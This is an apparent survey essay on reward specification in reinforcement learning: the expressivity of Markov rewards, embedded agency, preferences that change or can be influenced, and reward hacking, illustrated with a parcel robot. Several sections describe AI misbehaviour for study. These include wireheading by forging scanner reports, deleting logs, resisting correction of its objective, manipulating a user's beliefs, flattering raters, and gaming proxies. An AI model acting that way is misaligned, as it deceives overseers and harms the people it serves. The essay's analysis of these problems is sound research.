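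Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A company violates this if it prefers a fast delivery to a slow one but will not accept any chance of injury, however small, in return for speed. No gamble between the fast delivery and an injury is then exactly as good as the slow delivery, because any chance of injury makes the gamble worse, and with no chance of injury it is just the fast delivery, which is better.

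From these four axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the preferred distribution always has the higher average. A reward of some kind then exists automatically, because the designer can pay the change in u at every step. But that change may depend on everything that has happened so far. To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". If the same step t comes before two possible futures A and B, it may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but may not otherwise change it:

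u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The corridor task violates this axiom. Let A be keeping left in the west corridor and B keeping right there. The staff prefer A if the robot kept left in the east corridor and B if it kept right. Multiplying a fixed difference by a non-negative number cannot make it positive in one case and negative in the other.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about what the hypothesis means. One is that people prefer a policy if, from some length onwards, they prefer the histories it produces. Two policies that produce identical histories are then equally good, which rules out the earlier example of a demand about a state the agent never reaches. Another assumption lets the discount factor vary from step to step, whereas γ is constant in the standard MDP. A preference can therefore satisfy all five axioms and still not fit the standard formula for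 J(π). If the designer provides the reward, the axioms also apply to what the designer observes. The memory repair fits into the theorem because a designer who records the robot's last side can include that record in those observations.

### Several objectives, risk, and what the robot could have done

The axioms are exact but hard to apply to a task someone has in mind. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) directly examines when a Markov reward can express three familiar kinds of task. It requires the reward to reproduce the task's whole ordering of policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. If the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist. The designer could give a reward of 1 for each action that policy takes and 0 for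 any other, but would need to have the policy already.

The first kind of task has several objectives, each with its own reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose the robot can serve one of two floors each hour. Always serving the first floor gives the floors 10 and 0 points, always serving the second gives them 0 and 10, and tossing a coin each hour gives them 5 each on average. A company that judges policies by the worse-off floor's average will rank the coin toss first. Under a weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between the other two policies, so it can never beat both.

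The theorem also excludes strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. It excludes maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, and counting how many thresholds a policy meets. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold anyway.

Markov rewards also cannot express some attitudes to risk. Suppose the company values the robot's total points for the day by their square root, which makes it cautious. A certain 5 points is then worth about 2.24, and an even chance of 11 points or nothing is worth about 1.66, although the gamble has the higher average. An extra point is worth 1 if the robot has earned nothing so far, but about 0.27 if it has already earned 3. A Markov reward has to give the same step the same value in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two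 Markov rewards rank all conceivable courses of events in the same order, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express a curved transformation of another Markov reward's return, such as its square root or logarithm.

The word "conceivable" matters because many courses of events cannot happen in a particular building, and a reward with the right curvature may exist for those that can. But the designer would need to know the building in detail to write that reward, and the same reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

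The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call "modal", concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot never has to go back, but it must not enter a room whose door will lock behind it. For any one building, a designer can express this with a Markov reward by finding every such room and penalizing entry. No single reward can express it for all buildings, unless the instruction didn't depend on the building in the first place. If a caretaker changes a lock, the penalties are out of date even though the instruction still applies. Skalse and Abate consider designing a reward for each building unsatisfactory, because people use reinforcement learning largely to set tasks in environments they don't know in detail.

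Researchers have built specialised algorithms for some tasks of each of the three kinds. Skalse and Abate leave open how badly an agent performs when a designer approximates one of these tasks with an ordinary reward.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer can look for a more expressive formalism. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen formalisms and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. It is if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the second can.

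For many pairs of objective types, each can express tasks that the other cannot. In linear temporal logic, the designer writes a formula with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which is true or false of a whole sequence of events. The formula "always left or always right" expresses the corridor task directly. But because a formula has only two values, the logic cannot rank three deterministic policies in strict order when the environment is also deterministic, which an ordinary reward often can. Maximising the long-run average reward can express some orderings that discounted rewards cannot, but it ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. A "reward machine", which adds a finite memory to the reward, can express everything a Markov reward can and more. Yet Subramani and colleagues found orderings that reward machines cannot express but linear temporal logic and the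 long-run average can.

The formalisms at the top of the ordering can express almost anything, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general. The most expressive one is simply a ranking of all policies.

The paper also warns that some of its results depend on technical details that may have little practical significance. One formalism passes the return of a Markov reward through a function of the designer's choice. This is as expressive as assigning an arbitrary number to every possible history, but only because the definition lets the designer encode the whole history in the return. Suppose there are eight possible steps and γ is 0.1. The designer gives each step a different digit from 1 to 8 as its reward. A history that begins with steps 2, 7, 1 and 3 then has a return that begins 2.713. The rewards no longer measure anything and only label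 the steps, so the return is a complete record of the history, and the function can assign that history any value the designer likes. A similar result for multiple objectives needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 50,000 for an environment with 100 states and 5 actions. A formalism may therefore rank high in the ordering because its definition is loose, not because it is a useful way to state tasks.

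### Meaning and convenience

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics to describe this trade-off. The syntax of a goal is its form, such as a table of rewards and the rule for adding them up. Its semantics is what it refers to, which in their account is a preference between ways of behaving. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions that produce the same preferences mean the same thing. Goals with nearly the same meaning can still differ in how easy they are to use. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" call for similar behaviour, but the first is easier to plan from, since it takes less effort to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

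They list some existing goal languages in a table, part of which appears below. Many of the languages support dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

| Goal language | Convenience for computing | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Dynamic programming | The baseline |
| Distributional (keeps the whole spread of returns) | Dynamic programming; helps generalisation | Same as Markov reward |
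| Average reward | Dynamic programming | Greater |
| Constrained | Dynamic programming | Greater |
| Lexicographic (strict priorities) | No dynamic programming | Greater |
| Satisficing (good enough) | Unknown | Greater |
| Temporal logic | Dynamic programming; logical propositions | Greater, including conditions on time |
| Programs that produce rewards | Varied | Greater, including conditions on time |

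The last column oversimplifies by listing average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, since Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express orderings the other cannot. The middle column helps explain why Markov rewards remain the default despite their limits. Abel and Ho write that the field has arguably chosen its rules for combining rewards because they make values easy to compute.

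### How much does this matter to a designer?

Most of the parcel robot's earlier problems, such as the missing penalty for disturbing people, had nothing to do with expressivity. Abel and colleagues cite an observation by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A proof that suitable numbers exist does not make them easier to find, and a richer formalism usually gives the designer more to specify.

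Failing to express a task can also be harmless. In the corridors, the designer could reward the robot for keeping left. A fully trained robot would then always keep left, which would satisfy the staff. They like RR equally well, but the reward ranks it below both of the policies they dislike. This ranking becomes a problem if the robot cannot use the best policy. If building work blocks the left side of the west corridor, the robot can get 1 point per loop by keeping left in the east and right in the west, or nothing by keeping right in both. It will choose the first, and the staff will no longer know where to walk.

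In such a case an impossibility proof saves effort, because the designer can stop adjusting the rewards and change the state or the formalism instead. The proof is even more valuable when the rewards are learned rather than chosen by hand. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms for learning a reward from human judgements fit a Markov reward to the data, and so assume that one exists. Suppose the company shows staff pairs of recordings and asks which they prefer, and they always choose LL and RR over LR and RL. A standard method assumes that the probability of choosing a recording rises with its advantage in return. But any advantage the fitted reward gives LL over LR is an equal disadvantage for RR against RL, and the same holds for the other two comparisons. The best fit therefore gives all four policies the same return and predicts each answer with probability one half, even though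 the staff answered with perfect consistency.

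## What does the standard framework assume about agents and human values?

The staff in the corridor example agreed on what they wanted, and their wants didn't change. A designer who writes an MDP for the parcel robot assumes something similar before choosing any rewards. The designer also assumes that the robot is separate from the building and has one fixed task to solve. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a working office, and each has critics.

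### The agent stands outside its environment

Reinforcement learning is usually drawn as two boxes, an agent that sends actions and an environment that returns states and rewards. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to show what this diagram leaves out. Alexei plays a video game that he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can alter him. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can change her own workings. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent in Alexei's position, but a robot working in an office is in the same position as Emmy.

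In an MDP, the reward function is part of the definition of the problem, so no action can change it. In the building, the reward function is a program. Suppose it gives 50 points when a scanner on a desk reports a parcel, and the robot can send messages over the scanners' network. A delivery by the office route still scores 40 points, but forging a report takes one step and scores 49. The designer's MDP has no action for forging a report, so the office route is still the best one in every calculation. Alignment researchers call this kind of interference "wireheading", after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

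In one repair, which Demski and Garrabrant take from Daniel Dewey, the agent predicts what each plan will lead to and scores the prediction with its current function, instead of looking for the plan that will bring in the largest numbers. If that function scores the parcel's location, the robot will predict that a forged report leaves the parcel in the mailroom and will give the plan a low score. But it will also give a low score to a future in which an engineer has rewritten its function, even if the engineer is correcting a mistake.

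The MDP similarly omits self-modification. It treats a policy π as a rule separate from the states, so nothing in the environment can alter it. But the robot's actual policy is a file on a computer. If the robot can install updates or delete the logs it learns from, its action today affects which rule will choose its action tomorrow. J(π) doesn't account for this change because it scores a single rule followed throughout.

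Many guarantees for learning agents also require the true environment to be among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent inside its environment generally cannot meet this requirement because it is too small to store a complete model of the environment, which would have to include the agent and the model itself.

The case for separating the agent from its environment is that many systems cannot act across that boundary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classical planner or a theorem prover does a bounded amount of computation and stops. It has no preference for changing the conditions under which it stops, because it cannot represent the world it runs in. The separation is accurate enough for such a program. It is less secure for a system that writes and runs code on the machines that score it. There, the separation depends on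 permissions and locks, which engineers have to keep checking because the MDP looks the same after these safeguards fail.

### The task stays fixed and has a solution

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers have modelled environments carefully but have hardly modelled agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), but no standard model of an agent. A popular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one example of an agent, just as a particular maze is only one example of an environment.

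This "environment spotlight" leaves out whatever depends on the agent. Two robots with the same MDP have the same optimal policy, even if one has a tenth of the memory and has to choose each move before it finishes computing. The best program for the more limited robot may behave quite differently from the optimal policy, but the MDP defines only the optimal policy. Without a general model of agents, researchers also struggle to study embedded agency or to define, in general, the boundary between an agent and its environment.

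The paper's second target is the habit of treating learning as a search that ends. An agent learning backgammon or Go plays a vast number of games and can stop learning once it plays excellently. The MDP encourages this view because every standard finite MDP has an optimal policy that never needs to change. An office, however, keeps changing as people get used to the robot and builders close corridors. Suppose one robot learns a policy worth 37 points a trip and stops learning. A corridor closes halfway through the year, and its trips are worth 25 points from then on, so it averages 31 for the year. Another robot keeps trying alternatives, which wastes some trips, but it averages 34 throughout the year. Any test before the closure would have ranked the first robot higher.

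Abel and colleagues propose that researchers study agents as well as environments, and treat learning as adaptation that continues indefinitely. They leave open how to evaluate such learning. For instance, it is unclear whether researchers can still use regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, when no policy stays best.

Few people defend either habit outright. Abel and colleagues describe both as implicit, and say that "dogma" sounds more negative than they intend. The habits are better defended as productive, since the MDP provides both the guarantee of an optimal policy and the standard methods for computing one. A designer can also turn a changing task into a fixed one by adding the cause of the change, such as which corridors are open, to the state, but this works only for changes the designer foresees.

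### Preferences represent what people value

A robot that keeps adapting to what staff prefer still depends on those preferences being a good guide to their values. Tan and colleagues call approaches that treat preferences as basic "preferentist" and argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons.

A preference only ranks one option above another. If a worker prefers the robot to wait outside a meeting room, she may want to protect people's concentration or the confidentiality of their conversation. Either reason would keep the robot out of the meeting room, but only confidentiality would keep it away from an empty desk covered in personnel files. A system that has learned only her ranking has no basis for deciding which reason she has. Philosophers call concepts such as "honest" or "considerate" thick because they describe an act as well as evaluating it, and they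 call "better" thin because it only evaluates.

The designer could add "helpfulness" to the reward as a numerical feature, but Tan and colleagues think this oversimplifies the concept. Judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each value, then weighs the values against one another as far as they are willing to, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may not compare every pair of options.

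The gaps matter because some options may be incomparable. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone who cannot rank these options, and does not find them equally good, violates the completeness axiom. A reward function will rank them or score them as equal anyway, and a capable system that optimised it might steer people towards one of these lives.

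Defenders of complete preferences reply that someone with gaps in their preferences can lose by trading. Suppose a worker cannot rank a quiet office against a central one, but prefers a quiet office with a window to the same office without one. If she starts with the quiet office with a window, she might swap it for the central office, then swap that for the quiet office without a window, which she likes less than the one she started with. Tan and colleagues answer with work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. An agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that it likes less than one it has already given up, so the worker may take the central office but will then refuse the quiet office without a window. This answer has a drawback in the standard framework, because the agent must remember what it gave up, and a policy that depends only on the present offer cannot do so.

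A more practical defence is that a single number is compact and easy to optimise. Tan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip readily trade quality against cost, and a bounded system that optimises a reward for such a task can do only limited damage if the reward is slightly wrong. Tan and colleagues object to using the same method for a general assistant that serves a person across many settings for years.

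For assistants of this kind, they propose replacing the user's preferences with the standards of a role. They argue that current training already does something similar under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The raters are typically asked something like how well each response follows the instructions, so they are judging what good assistance is, which may differ from what they would want as users. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and still think on reflection that copyright holders should have a veto.

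On this account, a good assistant would admit that some options are hard to compare and leave the decision to the person. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them, and might refuse to harm others. The people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its standards. If they could not meet, designers might use the standards they would probably have agreed on.

The proposal still needs a formal representation. Somebody has to turn "a good assistant" into instructions for raters, and a reward model trained on their answers still converts each output into a number. The written standard is an improvement because people outside the company can read it and object to it, which is difficult with the reward model itself.

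### Preferences stay the same

Suppose the company measures disturbance with a monthly survey. After a year of interruptions, staff may complain less because they have stopped expecting to concentrate. The robot's score would then rise because its interruptions helped lower the standard by which staff judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP to describe such cases. It adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything internal that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different scores depending on the person's cognitive state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

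In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

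Suppose the system runs for three steps and adds up the scores Bob would give at each one. Doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he objects only at the first step. The system therefore converts him, although this is what he originally wanted least.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts. None of them works in all their examples.

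| Preferences used to score the system | What happens to Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | It converts him | Changing him can pay |
| Those he has at the end | It converts him, even over a single step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those he had at the start | It leaves him alone | A system that starts after his conversion will keep him converted |
| Those he would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | The system cannot help him improve on them |
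| Those he has at each step, with a ban on altering them | It leaves him alone | Often only inaction satisfies the ban |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | It leaves him alone, unless he is already converted | It ignores delayed harm |
| One set that the designer declares correct | It depends on the set | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Every set, with no plan allowed to be worse than inaction under any of them | It leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

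Scoring by a person's starting preferences can also lead the person to stop holding them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him one, even though, once he is a poet, he scores every further step at −10. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition.

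A short planning horizon does not solve the problem either. It prevents the system from converting Bob, since the conversion takes three steps to become worthwhile. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which raises the user's satisfaction now and lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon creates the opposite risk in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the change raises the long-run average score, a system that looks far enough ahead and scores each step by the preferences held at that step will cause it.

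We need a common scale for the two versions of Bob to defend the system's treatment of him on the grounds that his later satisfaction outweighs his earlier objection. If we divide the converted Bob's scores by ten, to −10 and 10, he still ranks every plan exactly as before. But over H steps, converting him now scores −100 + 10(H − 1), which is always less than the 10H from doing nothing. Before the rescaling, converting him scored higher than doing nothing after three steps. Now it never does, even though neither version of Bob has changed any preference, so learning what each of them prefers is not enough to settle whether the system should convert him.

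Another reply is to put Bob's views into the state and use one reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues show that an ordinary MDP can represent any of these ways of scoring if its state records the history. Bob's case therefore differs from the corridors, where no Markov reward could express the task. Each way of scoring Bob's case has a suitable reward, but someone must first decide which way is right.

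A designer cannot make that decision from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give a second example, in which a digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is lying tired on the couch, looking at her phone. She dislikes the nudge while tired but is glad of it once energised. Her table of scores is identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the table can do both. A richer description might separate the two cases, for instance by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false, but the designer would have to know that this was the relevant difference and find a way to measure it.

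Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already implicitly use one or another of these answers. Training a recommender on clicks resembles scoring by current preferences, while RLHF resembles scoring by final ones, because raters judge an output after it has affected them. That would give a chatbot an incentive to flatter or mislead the rater. These comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, and the worked cases are toy examples, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

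### Aligned with whom?

Bob's case involves one person at two times, but the same question arises for many people at once. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows a model from economics in which a "principal" delegates a task to an agent. An AI system may have many principals, including the "shareholders" who build, deploy, regulate or use it and the "stakeholders" it affects. Some people belong to both groups. LaCroix argues that a system is aligned only relative to particular principals, and only to some degree. The parcel robot might be well aligned with the mailroom manager, who wants quick deliveries, but badly aligned with the receptionist, whom it distracts by passing the desk forty times a day.

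On this view, the claim that "the robot is aligned" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. Averaging across people does not solve this, because an average hides how much of the disturbance falls on the receptionist. LaCroix similarly criticizes the usual form of RLHF for obscuring legitimate disagreement between groups.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, meaning that institutions have to keep deciding whose objectives count and how people can contest them. The paper gives no rule for making those decisions. Tan and colleagues go somewhat further and suggest that designers give extra weight to the people a system is most likely to harm, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm.

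LaCroix also describes where the standard picture works. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a narrow target that its designers could state precisely, and few people have a direct stake in how they stated it. The other assumptions in this section are also nearly true of AlphaFold, because predicting a protein's shape does not change how it folds, and nobody's preferences determine the right answer.

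### How to tell whether an assumption matters

The main reply to all these critics is that a model with false assumptions can still be the right one for a limited purpose. This reply applies Parker's view of models to their assumptions, and AlphaFold's success supports it. A critic therefore needs to show that correcting the assumption would change a decision someone has to make. For the parcel robot, the company could look for evidence of this in several ways.

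Engineers can test the boundary between robot and environment by listing every place where software calculates or stores the reward, then trying to alter the reward using only the robot's permissions. If they succeed, the boundary is unsafe, whether or not the robot has found the same method. They can also count the parcels on desks by hand and compare the total with the scanner reports.

The company can check whether the task has changed by running a frozen copy of the robot's policy on some trips and the learning robot on others. If the frozen copy falls behind over the months, the company needs a robot that keeps learning, and a test of final performance will mislead the company. If the two keep performing equally well, treating the task as fixed does no harm.

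Philosophers test whether two options are incomparable by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a manager cannot choose between a fast plan and a quiet plan for a robot. The designer makes the fast plan one minute faster and asks again. If the manager had thought the plans equally good, she would now choose the faster one. If she still cannot choose, a single reward will impose a ranking that she does not have. This affects the robot only if it will face that choice. The designer can also test whether the manager's stated preferences capture her reasons by checking whether a reward learned in one building predicts her choices in a very different one.

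The robot's effect on staff preferences is the hardest to test, because opinions would shift over a year anyway. The company can introduce the robot on randomly chosen floors first and survey everyone before and after. A difference between the floors would be evidence that the robot had changed what people want. The company would then work out the best policy under the old preferences and under the new ones. If the best route is the same under both, the company can keep using a fixed reward for choosing routes. If not, the company cannot tell from the survey which set of preferences should count.

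## When does a simplified objective mislead the system that optimises it?

Even a company that has settled whose preferences count and knows exactly what it wants from its robot could write a simplified reward function, because the full one would take too long to write or measure. This proxy may agree with the company's judgement on every trip anyone has looked at and still mislead a system that searches for the highest score.

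### A robot that cleans three rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values these rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot gets 1 point for each. This proxy scores a clean attic and a clean kitchen equally, although the owner prefers the kitchen, but it never reverses one of the owner's rankings. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 to the owner and any single room at most 2, so the owner also always prefers more clean rooms.

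If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy fails. It gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen, while the owner values them at 2.5 and 3. If the battery lasts long enough for either job but not both, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom, which the owner values less.

Leaving a room out of the proxy is also harmful only in some cases. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom reverses none of the owner's rankings. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks it above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much. In this house, an omission is safe if the rooms left out are worth no more in total than any single room kept in.

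### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy return and lowers the true return. The functions are unhackable if no such pair exists. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may treat two policies as equal when the owner prefers one of them.

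If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the proxy that counts cleaned rooms is unhackable only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, scores an average of 1.1 but is worth only 1.15.

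Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for every finite environment. If the robot may use any stochastic policy, meaning any fixed set of probabilities for its actions in each state, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. This is because each return is a weighted sum of the policy's visit counts. If two such sums increase in different directions, and the policy can be adjusted slightly in any direction, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

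The theorem holds for any set of policies with some room for these adjustments. So designers can't avoid its conclusion by considering only policies whose proxy return is close to the best, or only nearly deterministic policies.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find this second function by gradually changing the original into one that reverses the ranking of some policies. Two policies must tie before the first reversal, and the function at that tie is the one they need, because it has not yet reversed any ranking.

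However, the designer cannot always choose which policies will tie. A "simplification", in the paper's sense, removes some distinctions between policies while keeping every tie in the original. Some reward functions have no useful simplification, even for a finite set of policies. In one environment with two states and two actions, any reward that gives three of the four deterministic policies the same return also gives the fourth that return, so it does not distinguish between any of the four.

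These results show that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a reward for a narrow task can't leave out people's broader values without sometimes conflicting with them, unless it ranks the policies exactly as those values do. Reward designers commonly hope to avoid such conflicts. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards to find a policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy before deployment. Restricting the choice of policies also helps. If the parcel robot may use only ten fixed routes, the company can compare the proxy's ranking with the staff's for all 45 pairs of routes.

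### What happens to the things an objective omits

The three rooms compete only if the battery is limited, but in many problems improving one thing always uses up something else. Suppose the parcel robot's behaviour has two valuable qualities, speed (a) and quiet (b), which must add up to 10. The behaviour's true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either quality adds less value than the one before.

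The best split is 5 and 5, worth about 4.47. Suppose the robot starts at a = 1 and b = 9, worth 4, and its reward depends only on speed. As a increases, the proxy keeps rising, but the true value rises only until a = 5, then falls to 4 at a = 9 and 3.16 at a = 10, when no quiet is left.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this pattern in general. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, a physical constraint limits how much of them is possible at once, and the robot's objective includes only some of them. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise its score.

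Shifting everything to speed would do no harm if the true value were a + b instead of √a + √b. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm can be as large as you like. First, for any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when extra units of an attribute become less valuable or take more resources to obtain. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimising any fixed proxy that increases with the attributes it mentions will then eventually push the true value down to the chosen level or below. This is not guaranteed if the first condition fails.

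The second condition explains why the loss in the speed example stopped at 3.16, because quiet could not fall below zero. Suppose instead that b can go below zero, as staff goodwill might, and that the value is −2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ. An even split, a = b = 5, gives a value of about −0.06. At a = 20 and b = −10, the value is about −1,024, and it keeps falling as more is moved from b to a.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only advertising revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and it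 eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

A proxy can also mislead an agent by rewarding something the true objective does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that must pass through an instrumental state, valuable only as a step towards its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy adds a reward of M/20 for each step in the instrumental state, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, the parcel robot might never leave its charging dock if the designer adds a small reward for being charged.

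### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a true gain. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make the robot reliably protect things that nobody has listed.

The second is to let people change the proxy as the robot works, so that it rewards whichever attributes matter most at the moment. At a = 1 and b = 9, another unit of speed adds about 0.41 to the true value, while losing a unit of quiet subtracts about 0.17, so people should reward speed until a reaches 5. This guarantees improvement only if the robot works slowly enough for people to react and never wastes resources. A wasteful robot could sacrifice a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in speed, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately.

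The process converges to the best possible state if people combine both remedies and the value and constraint functions have suitably regular shapes. At each step, people reward a trade between the most and least important attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged.

The main weakness is that people have to see every attribute and judge how much each one matters, but the parcel company's original problem was that nobody had measured annoyance. People also need to keep the power to change the objective. Experience with language models suggests that updates help only up to a point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

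### Optimising a proxy harder

The speed example shows true value rising and then falling as a system optimises its proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated environments. These included grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make a series of ten proxies. They then trained policies on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure, which they controlled by varying how random the policies were.

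True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size. The rewards were randomly generated, and designers do not choose proxies by blending in random numbers, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

The study's more general contribution is to explain the drop. Suppose someone wants to go as far north as possible but follows a compass that points 63° east of north. At first they move north as well as east. Then they reach a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. To go any further in the compass direction, they have to move south-east along the wall, which takes them back south. If the compass had been wrong by only 30°, they would have moved north-west along the wall and kept getting further north.

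Each policy produces a combination of visit counts across states. An agent can't visit every state all the time, so the possible combinations form a solid shape with flat faces. An optimiser first moves in the direction of the proxy reward, then has to turn each time it reaches a face. A larger angle between the proxy and true rewards makes it more likely that one of these turns will lead the optimiser in a direction that reduces true reward.

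Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit on the angle, and training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour is too small to rule out a loss of true reward. Stopping early prevented the drop in every experiment, but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The compass example shows why the rule is cautious. Suppose the walker knows only that the compass is wrong by at most 30°. If the compass points 30° east of north, the true goal could be due north or as far as 60° east of north. Sliding north-west would help if the goal were due north, but do harm if it were 60° east of north, so the rule tells the walker to stop at the wall in both cases. If the designer sets the limit on the angle too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

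### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want in the behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definition of reward hacking. They require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that a base policy, such as typical human driving, produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders without it counting as reward hacking, unless optimisation leads to a result worse than the base policy.

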